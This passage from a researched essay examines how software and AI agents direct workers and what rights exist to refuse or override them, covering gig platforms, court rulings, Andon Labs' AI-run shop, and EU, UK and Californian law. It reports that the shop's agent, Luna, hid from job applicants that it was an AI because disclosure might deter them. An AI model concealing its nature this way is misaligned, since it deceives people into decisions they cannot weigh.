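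A government can remove this kind of pressure without giving anyone a right to refuse. In January 2026, after nationwide protests by platform workers, India's government moved to restrict ten-minute delivery guarantees. Ravi, a courier in Delhi, had told Human Rights Watch that companies threatened to cut his earnings and fine him if he was late.

### How small choices produce consent

Many drivers nevertheless feel in control. Lindsey Cameron, a management scholar who drove part-time for three years, tries to explain this in *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024). She builds on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a Chicago machine shop in the 1970s. He found that his colleagues treated production quotas as a game, and that playing it led them to accept the rules.

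Cameron finds that ride-hailing drivers use two kinds of tactics with the app. Drivers who use what she calls engagement tactics mostly follow the app's nudges. Those who use deviance tactics try to manipulate the app, for example by declining several rides in a row in the hope of raising surge prices, the higher fares charged when passengers outnumber drivers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is algorithmic management too controlling* adds that drivers turn the app on and off or move to busier areas. These choices give drivers a sense of skill and keep them online, which is one of the company's main aims.

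On this account, declining rides can help make a driver cooperative. She feels free because she turned down three trips this morning, and she accepts the fourth at a price the platform set. Cameron calls this a "good bad" job, one that attracts workers despite serious structural problems. Cameron's method can show how this happens but not how common it is. A sceptic could also reply that drivers who say they value their choices may be judging their own lives correctly.

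Not all resistance helps the platform. For *Working with Machines* (2015), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers. Some switched off the app in neighbourhoods where they didn't want passengers. Others wanted a break without losing a guaranteed hourly payment, so they parked among other drivers' cars, where the system was unlikely to offer them a ride. Because they avoided getting an offer, they had no refusal on their record. The Polish clerks who adjusted people's answers instead of overruling the computer did something similar.

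Workers have also tried refusing together. In 2021 Bloomberg reported on #DeclineNow, a campaign that urged DoorDash couriers to reject every order below about $7 to force the system to raise its offers. Each courier who joined gave up the benefits of a high acceptance rate, while those who stayed out could accept the better offers. A union can share these losses among its members, but self-employed couriers in the United States have no recognised right to form one.

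### What workers' reports and trip records show

Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Of these, 65 were fearful or very fearful of deactivation, which means losing access to their accounts, and 40 had experienced it at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the platform eventually cleared them. Most of the 40 found the explanation unclear or received none.

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that its survey does not represent all platform workers. A drivers' association helped to recruit the respondents, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. Human Rights Watch interprets the cases in which workers were cleared as a sign of frequent error. In some of them, the platform may instead have suspended the worker as a precaution, for example while it investigated a serious complaint. The worker loses income either way. Lucy M., a courier in Texas,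 got her account back after a week, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent.

Obedience doesn't always protect workers either. The grocery service Shipt told Sandra C. that more than 10% of her deliveries were late, though screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She took the required online course because she thought it would be easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not taking it, and she had to repeat it twice before she could work again.

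Drivers can also use data-protection law to obtain their own records. Binns and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. Most of the drivers earned less per hour after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which varies fares and pay from trip to trip. In a Dutch class action, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of drivers in the Dutch data lost hourly income, with an average fall of €7,508 a year. For the British data, the estimate was 66.7%, with an average fall of £5,337.

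Oxera prepared its figures for one side of a lawsuit, and slightly more than half of the Dutch drivers had not lost income. Drivers who ask for their data may also differ from those who don't. These studies measure pay for completed trips, not penalties for declined ones. To measure those penalties, a researcher would need every offer each driver received, whether the driver accepted it, and the offers that followed. Platforms have this information but have not published it.

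Veena Dubal's *Data Laws at Work* (2025) describes how James Farrar, a British driver, sued Uber to be given the rights of a worker. Uber argued that he was free to run his own business, and showed that in one 91-hour week he had refused 60% of the rides it sent him without being disciplined. The UK Supreme Court later ruled that the drivers were workers. Farrar's record is good evidence that Uber did not always enforce its acceptance rate, but it doesn't show whether those refusals affected the rides he was offered later.

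### Deactivation in court

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three rulings on how the EU's limits on fully automated decisions apply to drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company.

Uber deactivated four drivers for alleged fraud. It said its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that two members of a risk team then made the decision. A lower court accepted this in 2021 because the two employees had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

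The appeal court wanted evidence that Uber's employees had influenced the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not show how they had done so for three of the drivers, and nothing suggested that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding. The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023), so in law the software had decided alone. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him first, which made real human involvement plausible.

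Uber had to prove that its risk team had examined every file with care, and it could not. The team may still have done so, and the court did not find that the team was powerless. Usually the burden of proof falls on outsiders who suspect that human reviewers simply approve a system's decisions, as it does on the families suing UnitedHealth.

The court held that the "fraud probability score" Ola gave each driver was itself an automated decision, because it had significant effects and no human took part in producing it. Ola had argued that the test was whether it made its final decisions automatically. The court also counted drivers' "earning profiles" and the allocation of trips as automated decisions. This matters for refusal because a platform can punish a driver who declines too often merely by sending her worse trips.

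The drivers gained less than they had hoped. Ola had to explain its main criteria, but it listed factors, including a driver's history of accepting and cancelling bookings, without saying how much each counted. Dubal, like Donoghue, doubts that better explanations would solve the problem, and argues that the law should prohibit harmful practices instead of requiring companies to describe them.

Regulators can impose larger penalties. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022 (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority found that software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and had permanently removed some with persistently low ratings. Uber is appealing. It says suspensions were usually brief and it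 never automated permanent deactivation, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

These decisions concern how a platform ends someone's work, and none gives a driver the right to decline a job without consequences. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2026, also regulates human oversight of such decisions.

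### Warehouses and other workplaces

Employers have adopted similar methods for staff on ordinary contracts. A former worker at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore claimed that the company had fired him for legally protected activity. In a September 2018 letter to the American labour relations board, which The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon answered that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at the warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year, out of a workforce of some 2,500.

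When The Verge asked about this, Amazon said that supervisors could override the process and denied that an automatic system dismissed employees. It emphasised the supervisors' role when answering a charge that nobody was in control, but emphasised the software when accused of retaliation by a manager. The two accounts could both be true if the system issued the notices and supervisors seldom stopped them. Amazon did not give the number of overrides, which would show which account was closer to the truth.

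Warehouse targets can also rise as workers speed up. Leaked documents that Dubal cites indicate that Amazon workers risked dismissal if their productivity fell into the lowest 25%. Some workers are always in that group, however fast everyone works, so a worker who stops to question an instruction is competing with colleagues who don't. The Baltimore figures suggest that Amazon did not dismiss everyone in the group, since about 12% of staff there lost their jobs this way in a year.

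The best evidence on how widely such tools are used is a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It covered 15 uses of software, from assigning shifts to punishing poor performance. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

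Those totals include firms that use a simple program to draw up the rota, with or without AI, so they don't show that nine in ten American firms have an AI boss. Only 14% of managers across all six countries reported a tool for sanctioning poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance. The survey had no question about whether staff may refuse the software's instructions. Totals also vary with the questions asked. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an EU survey from October 2026 in which 42% of small and medium-sized firms used AI or algorithmic management.

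Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools reported at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable when a decision was wrong. But 60% thought the tools had improved their own decisions.

Fewer studies cover the staff in such workplaces. A survey of Swedish warehouse workers, summarised by the think tank FEPS, found that those under more algorithmic control reported less autonomy and less trust between themselves and their employer. Weak labour protection alone is unlikely to explain this, because Sweden has strong unions. However, the warehouses that use the most software may have had harder jobs to begin with.

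### The case for the platforms

Workers often choose gig work for its freedom. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 49% of American platform workers cited control over their schedule as a major reason for doing it, and 35% cited wanting to be their own boss. Nearly eight in ten rated their experience positively. Lyft told Human Rights Watch that its work fits around commitments that nine-to-five jobs don't allow for. Chen and colleagues (2019), a team that included Uber staff, estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's flexible hours as they would from a less flexible arrangement.

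When a Dutch union argued in court that Uber drivers were employees, several drivers took Uber's side and said they were independent entrepreneurs. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling*.

This evidence is strong on drivers' freedom to choose their hours but weaker on their freedom to refuse trips. A driver can choose to work only from noon to two, which most employees cannot do, but she can still face a penalty for declining a trip during those hours. Drivers who depend on the income are also less free to refuse. A parent with rent due cannot ignore a Quest as easily as a student who drives on Saturdays. Platform work was the main job for 31% of Pew's respondents and for 42% of those on low incomes.

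Penalties for refusal also protect customers. Ge and colleagues (2016) sent research assistants to order rides in Boston and found that UberX drivers cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names. A platform that hides destinations and discourages cancellations makes it harder for drivers to avoid black passengers or poor districts. DoorDash's 70% threshold may put pressure on couriers, but it lets them decline three offers in ten and keep their priority, while very few employees could turn down that share of their work.

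### What carries over to salaried officers and soldiers

An insurer could copy these incentives almost unchanged. Suppose Hanna Brandt loses her quarterly bonus if she overrides the claims system in more than 2% of cases. In a quarter with 1,000 cases, she would lose it on her 21st override. She would probably save her overrides for the worst errors and let the burst-pipe denial stand if it came late in the quarter. The insurer would record high agreement with its system and might take this as proof that the system was accurate. It could avoid the problem by not counting overrides that a reviewer upheld. Platforms could do the same for refusals on safety grounds.

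Cameron's findings may also apply to Brandt. If the insurer let her choose the order of her files, the wording of her letters and her breaks, she might feel in control of her work while the system made every decision that mattered to customers. This is a guess, because Cameron studied people who chose when to work and could see what each choice earned.

The reasons for refusing are less comparable. Drivers mostly decline trips that would cost them money or put them in danger, whereas Brandt would be refusing in order to protect a customer, at some disadvantage to herself and with nothing to gain. Acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence of how often officers would refuse an instruction that harms someone else.

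Employers also have less need for indirect pressure than platforms do. As Dubal points out, employers can give orders, whereas a platform that did so would weaken its claim that its drivers are self-employed. In return for taking orders, Brandt has some protection. Her salary doesn't fall each time she pauses over a file, and in most of Europe her employer needs a good reason to dismiss her. A driver can log off or open a rival app, but each refusal reduces her income.

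Soldiers don't work through an app, and they can't quit as gig workers can. The army pays them the same whether a day brings two orders or 20, so bonuses and thresholds would have little effect. But it can imprison them for disobedience, which makes refusing far more dangerous for a soldier than for a driver. A soldier's refusal is also far more likely to stop the act, because a commander in the field may have no other crew within range, while a platform can pass a declined trip to another driver within seconds.

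## Trials in which a language model manages staff

People at the platform companies write the formulas that their apps use to direct drivers and couriers. A language model can both write and apply the rules, and one has done so since April 2026 at Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and prints. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, runs the shop as an experiment.

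### Luna's powers

The lab signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It works through email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras, which also let it watch the staff. Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6 and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Opus 4.8, so the lab may have switched models.

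Luna can also change people's hours. *On Running a Real Business*, a post signed by Luna, lists schedule changes among the decisions that no human approved first. Problems that Luna could not solve, such as a broken checkout tool, went to what the post calls "the Board".

Luna recruited staff through the job site Indeed and offered some applicants work after one phone call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell them it was an AI, on the grounds that this would "likely deter good applicants". Il Sole 24 Ore reports that it admitted being an AI only under pressure, such as when a candidate asked it to turn on its camera. Applicants who don't know their manager would be software can't consider that before they accept the job.

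The staff could do little without Luna. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something. Customers order by talking to Luna on a blue telephone, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take cash or a card. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs they bought arrived broken. The employee could not override the system even when it had stopped working, just as a motor-vehicle clerk cannot accept proof of insurance on a phone.

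### Seventeen late shifts

Luna wrote a staff handbook before it hired anyone. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could result in dismissal. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Luna did not apply its own policy because it had lost track of the handbook. A language model can work only with the text in its context window, so an agent that runs for months has to store notes and search for them later, and it won't apply a rule it fails to retrieve.

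After some weeks the lab stepped in and prompted Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the policy but recommended only a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Someone at the lab then told it that the worker had already received warnings, and Luna recommended dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) adds that Luna had advised handling the matter in a conversation, which meant a human would have to do it.

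The dismissal took place in July, according to 观察者网's *首个被AI老板开除的人类员工* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays *Time* magazine's reporting. Andon Labs announced it on 14 August and said that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human before. Amazon's lawyer had already described software that generated dismissals in 2018, so the new element was the use of a language model.

The people who approved Luna's recommendation were not independent reviewers, because they had also started the review, asked a leading question and supplied the fact that changed the answer. An employer could do this deliberately by prompting an agent until it recommended what the employer wanted, then telling the worker that the AI had decided. The software would then be blamed for a human decision, the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone.

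Reports also differ on how Luna had treated the worker until then. The Next Web describes months of escalating warnings and extra training, while The Star writes that Luna routinely forgave the lateness. If Luna did give warnings, it had lost track of those too.

### The same case in front of seven models

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal in all three runs, and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The lab later tried the much older GPT-4o, which chose dismissal in 20% of runs. The detailed figures come from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in *The Decoder*, and are somewhat uncertain because the summary dates the shop's opening a year too early. *The Star* also reports that the most advanced models agreed with Luna and weaker ones were more hesitant.

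With only three runs, a model that recommended dismissal half the time would still recommend it every time in one test out of eight. The replays also concerned a single worker with a terrible record, so they can't show what the models would do in a less clear-cut case.

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded the lab, has warned that developers are training models to be "more ruthless", but the comparison is poor evidence of that. He thinks a human manager would have dismissed this worker much sooner, so the stronger models may just be better at noticing that a rule applies to a worker's record.

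The models were lenient about hiring. When Luna looked for a replacement, it favoured a candidate who had missed the first scheduled interview, and in all 21 replays the models recommended hiring this person. After the lab reminded the models of the previous employee's behaviour, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. None of the referees could be reached, but Luna gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. The lab then insisted on at least one reference, and the candidate did not get the job.

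In both episodes a reminder from a person changed the agent's advice. Workers under such a manager would therefore depend heavily on whoever can prompt it and on what that person chooses to mention. A worker without access to the agent's instructions or stored notes would be at a disadvantage in any dispute with someone who has access.

The lab could use the same method to study refusal. It could write a case in which an employee declines a mistaken instruction and gives a good reason, then count how often each model treats the refusal as misconduct.

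### Whether anyone refused

The dismissed worker had disobeyed Luna. Citing the lab's post, Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew permission, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker announced a trip to a different shop, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the store. According to TechFeed, Luna's stated reasons for the dismissal included ignored instructions and lateness.

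Disobeying an AI thus counted against a worker who lost their job, though lateness alone would have justified the dismissal under the handbook. These refusals were unlike those Hanna Brandt might make, because the worker was not declining to do something harmful. Leaving a shop unattended is a bad idea whether a person or an AI forbids it.

An agent called Mona runs the lab's café in Stockholm. In its first week of buying stock, it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. According to the lab's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the baristas told Mona that they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The staff understood the kitchen better than Mona did and corrected it without penalty. They later displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and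 named it the "Hall of Shame", which suggests that they weren't afraid of their manager.

The staff in San Francisco may have had little to refuse. A remaining employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The employee had found the dismissed colleague unreliable and strange to work with, and worried more about Luna's failure to make money than about being dismissed next.

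### What the lab's safeguards prevent

The lab is these workers' legal employer, guarantees their pay and can overrule Luna, so they are not bound to Luna in the way that a courier is bound to an app. When the shop opened, the lab wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but qualified this with "for now," according to Fortune (2026).

A worker who received a lawful and merely foolish instruction could not count on this protection. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the lab intervenes only if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision, although in practice it has intervened more often, prompting the dismissal and blocking the replacement.

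Without guaranteed pay, Luna could punish a refusal without dismissing anyone, because it draws up the rota and could give fewer shifts to an employee who argued. Nobody would review that, because each week's rota would look like an ordinary business decision. The worker would be in much the same position as a driver who suspects she is getting worse trips because she declined others.

Human review matters because the agent's memory is unreliable. The missing handbook happened to protect a worker who was often late, but the same fault could hurt a punctual one. Luna might approve a day off by email, lose track of the message and record an unexplained absence. A person who checked the emails would quickly find the mistake, but an agent with sole power to dismiss might never look. Such a lapse is plausible, since Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and had to email every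 employee to ask someone to come in.

Removing the lab as employer would be a bigger change. If one of the software-governed companies that Bayern describes owned the shop, the staff would have nobody to call when Luna gave a bad instruction, though they could still sue the company for unpaid wages, and any Californian rule on dismissals could still apply to it.

An ordinary shop that bought a similar agent would remain the legal employer. But it would have much less reason to guarantee everyone's pay or have staff study each recommendation, since it would be buying the agent to save managers' time. Those two safeguards, which leave Luna's staff free to ignore it, are therefore the most likely to disappear.

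### A demonstration by an interested company

Most of what is known about the shop comes from Andon Labs, which benefits commercially from headlines about an AI boss. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its backer Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". Barmann regards the shop as partly a stunt but also a possible sign of what ordinary businesses will do.

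Some of the lab's account is more credible because it is unflattering, such as its admission that the agent forgot the rules and needed reminding before it acted. The visitors who failed to buy their mugs and the employee who spoke to Pirate Wires, who did not share the lab's interest in the story, also support the view that the agent was a weak manager.

The shop shows that a language model can recruit people, set their hours and recommend dismissing one of them while a company remains their legal employer. A single demonstration can also reveal unexpected faults, such as an AI manager losing its own handbook. With about three employees, the shop can't show how often AI managers treat staff badly. Because the lab pays the employees whatever happens, it also can't show how staff would behave if they needed the agent's approval to keep their income.

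The gift shop trial also offers little support for the large gains in output that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed labour. Ynet reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, and that Petersson blamed Luna's leniency and lack of business sense. The Next Web reports that the lab never expected a profit. A human manager might well have lost money too, since the shop was new and had rent to pay.

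### Strangers hired by an agent

RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world without a human employer in between. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and agents can contact them directly or post a task with a fee.

Workers on the site can turn down any task without risking a salary. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, tried the site soon after its launch and accepted a job delivering flowers to Anthropic for $110. Rogers stopped answering after discovering that the job was a publicity exercise for an AI start-up. The agent sent ten messages in less than a day and then wrote to Rogers's work email address, but this nuisance was the only penalty.

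Rogers could ignore the agent because a reporter doesn't live on such fees. A worker who did would face the same pressures as couriers, and might have more trouble getting paid because it is unclear who owes the money. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to a contract. Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract without a human reviewing it, and the natural reading is that the contract binds whoever put the agent to work. But the worker may know that person only by a username or a cryptocurrency wallet.

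The person behind the agent might also deny wanting the task done. A court could reply that people who let software make offers for them must honour those offers, but this is harder to apply when an agent invents a task its owner never considered than when a shop's website charges the wrong price. The worker might try to hold the marketplace responsible instead. Marketplaces usually present themselves as mere intermediaries, though the UK Supreme Court did not treat similar wording as decisive when it ruled on Uber's drivers.

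In an earlier Andon Labs project, agents ran the lab's seven vending machines and could ask the lab to restock them for a fee, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The lab knew whose agents they were and could decline. Someone hired through RentAHuman can also decline, but may know much less about what the task is for. An agent that split a harmful job among several strangers might therefore meet no refusals. A system directing soldiers could split a job in the same way.

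## Statutes: rights to override, review or refuse an AI's decision

Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate decisions that software makes about people. Most of their laws protect the person affected by a decision, such as a customer whose claim fails or a driver who loses an account. They seldom give rights to an officer like Hanna Brandt, who has to carry out the decision. When a law does let staff override a system, it is usually to protect someone else.

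### The European right to human intervention

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

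Whether Brandt's customer has this right depends on Brandt's power to change the decision. The insurer could argue that software did not decide alone, because an employee issued the letter. European data-protection authorities rejected this kind of argument in their guidelines on Article 22. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Brandt lacks that authority, so the denial of the burst-pipe claim is probably a fully automated decision.

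The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency only supplied scores, and banks decided who got a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

An officer's lack of power can therefore strengthen the customer's rights. The insurer can either give Brandt real authority over claims, so that Article 22 no longer applies to them, or keep her bound and have other people review denials when customers ask. Reviewing on request is probably cheaper, because few people ask, as the American nursing-home appeals showed.

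Article 22 protects Brandt only when she is the person affected, for example if software cut her pay without any human involvement. It doesn't stop a manager from disciplining her for refusing to issue a letter. The GDPR does give that kind of protection to data protection officers, whom many organisations must appoint to monitor how they handle personal data. Article 38 forbids employers to instruct these officers on how to do their job, or to dismiss or penalise them for doing it.

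### What remains in the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. A company no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to automate a significant decision. It can usually rely on its own legitimate interests, though stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

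The company must still tell the person affected about the decision, let them respond to it, provide human intervention if they want it and let them contest the outcome. The Act applies these safeguards wherever a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement", so a British insurer could not avoid them by having a clerk approve decisions without reviewing them.

The change makes little difference to Brandt's customer, since an insurer could often already rely on the insurance contract. It matters more to people who have no contract yet, such as job applicants. An employer used to need a good reason to let software reject them, but now it generally can as long as it reviews the rejections that applicants dispute. The Act does not give the recruiter who sends the rejections a right to withhold one.

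### The AI Act requires an override, but not for everyone

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output in any particular case, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

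These articles would rule out a high-risk system that nobody could overrule, but the organisation chooses who can overrule the system. Forty officers could work under binding instructions while only one supervisor, in another building, had the power to reverse those instructions. The Act also doesn't expressly forbid an employer from cutting that supervisor's bonus for reversing too many decisions. The supervisor would have to persuade a court that this penalty denied them the "authority" or "support" that Article 26 requires, and the court might agree.

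The duties apply only to uses on the Act's high-risk list. The list includes software that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits, which could cover a scheme like Poland's profiling of the unemployed. It also includes software that estimates a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does. For insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. Software that decides household claims is not on it, so Article 14 would not require Brandt's insurer to give anyone an override.

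The dashboard that counts Brandt's overrides is probably on the Act's list of high-risk systems, because the list includes software that monitors and evaluates staff. The insurer would then have to inform Brandt and her workplace representatives before using it, and appoint someone who could overrule its assessment of her. This would give her more protection against the dashboard than she has against the software that gives her instructions. Soldiers have no protection under the Act against either kind of software if it is used only for military purposes, because the Act excludes such systems.

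None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in the summer. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's approval at the end of June. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amending regulation moved the start date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and left the human oversight duties unchanged. For high-risk AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, the duties start in August 2028.

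Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who regards the Act as overregulation, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and concludes that the EU has only given itself more time. Officers who would have gained an override must wait another 16 months. Some may wait longer, because a system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although the Act sets a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities.

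### Staff who oversee platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 contains the clearest protection for an officer who overrules software. Suppose the software at a delivery company in Lisbon recommends closing a courier's account for fraud because he appeared to be in two places at once. An officer on the company's risk team finds that the courier changed phones that day and keeps the account open.

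Under Article 10, the platform must ensure that the people who oversee its automated systems have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override decisions. It may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them badly for doing this job. If Sousa's manager cut her bonus because she overruled the system too often, she could challenge the cut.

The protection covers only people the platform has put in charge of oversight. It would probably not cover a call-centre agent who noticed the same mistake but whose job was to read the system's decisions to couriers, or a courier who declined a delivery.

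Couriers have different rights. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Article 11 lets workers demand an explanation of automated decisions and requires written reasons for serious ones, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. A symbolic check like the one the Amsterdam court found at Uber would not satisfy Article 10 if national courts read "human" as the Dutch judges did.

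Article 12 bears more directly on refusal because it forbids platforms to use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their health. A bonus that pushes an exhausted driver to accept another trip might breach this rule, as might a delivery deadline that a courier can meet only by running red lights. But Article 12 covers only workers with an employment relationship, so it does not protect a courier who is legally self-employed from undue pressure, though that courier still has the right to a review under Article 11.

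Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a government missed that date, Sousa could not normally enforce Article 10 directly against a private company. National courts would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the European Commission could take the government to court.

The directive doesn't cover ordinary employers such as Brandt's. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law on algorithmic management that would cover all workers. Among other things, it wanted a human to make every decision to dismiss or discipline workers or change their pay. The Commission planned to propose a Quality Jobs Act by the end of 2026 and consulted unions and employers on algorithmic management while preparing it. Like the directive, Parliament's request concerns decisions about workers,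 so such a law would help Brandt if software tried to dismiss her but not if it told her to deny a claim.

### California's rule on dismissals

California has gone further than the federal government on AI at work. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that he objected to its "overly broad restrictions" and to requiring businesses to give notice of even innocuous tools. A narrower version, SB 947, passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027.

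The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, works as follows:

1. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
2. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision.
3. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
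4. When the employer announces a decision that relied primarily on the system, it must tell the employee so in writing, confirm that a human reviewed it and name a person to contact.

The employee can then ask for a description of the personal data the system used. The law covers public employers as well as companies, so it protects a Californian police officer or benefits clerk.

Corroboration may be a weak check, because the reviewer may use the data that produced the output as well as personnel files, colleagues' assessments or witness interviews. If an agent like Luna approved a day off but later failed to account for it and recorded an absence, a reviewer who looked only at the attendance log would confirm the absence, and the law doesn't require the reviewer to read the emails as well.

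The rule also tests whether the output is accurate, not whether the employee deserves punishment. If Brandt worked in California and lost her job after 21 overrides, a reviewer could corroborate the decision by confirming the count, without checking whether the 21 customers were entitled to their money.

Its scope is also uncertain because the text doesn't define "disciplinary decision", so an employer might argue that giving someone fewer shifts is ordinary scheduling. But in a dispute over corroboration, once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

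Employees cannot sue under the law themselves and depend on the state's labor commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators weakened the bill. They removed the right to sue, replaced "worker" with "employee", dropped deactivation from the decisions covered, and replaced a right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description. These changes matter most to app-based drivers, whom a 2020 California ballot measure generally treats as independent contractors.

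SB 947 forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it, complain of a violation or help to enforce it. It's less clear whether this protects the reviewer. A personnel officer who prevents a dismissal because she concludes that an output is misleading has done what the law requires, and she could argue that she helped to enforce it. But the retaliation clause doesn't mention reviewers, whereas the Platform Work Directive explicitly protects oversight staff. An employer could also assign the next review to someone more likely to accept the AI's output.

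Another provision bars an employer from using a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against those workers. A warehouse could not, for example, give pickers worse shifts because its software expected them to walk away from dangerous racking. The insurer could still send doubtful claims to officers who seldom object, because Brandt has no legal right to object to such claims.

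### California's health workers

On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom also signed one bill about clinical software, AB 1979, and vetoed another, AB 2575, which contained the stronger protection for staff.

AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when AI informs their care of a patient. It also forbids these organisations to use AI to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in clinical work that legally requires a licence. Such an outright ban on a type of AI instruction is unusual. A clinic could not use software to guide a receptionist through a task reserved for nurses, however good the instructions were.

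The clinical software rules in GovBuddy's text of *AB 1979* (2026) do not ban retaliation. Medical boards can act against doctors who break the rules, and licensing boards can seek a court order against unlicensed practice, but a nurse whose hospital disciplines her for overruling an alert gets no new way to complain.

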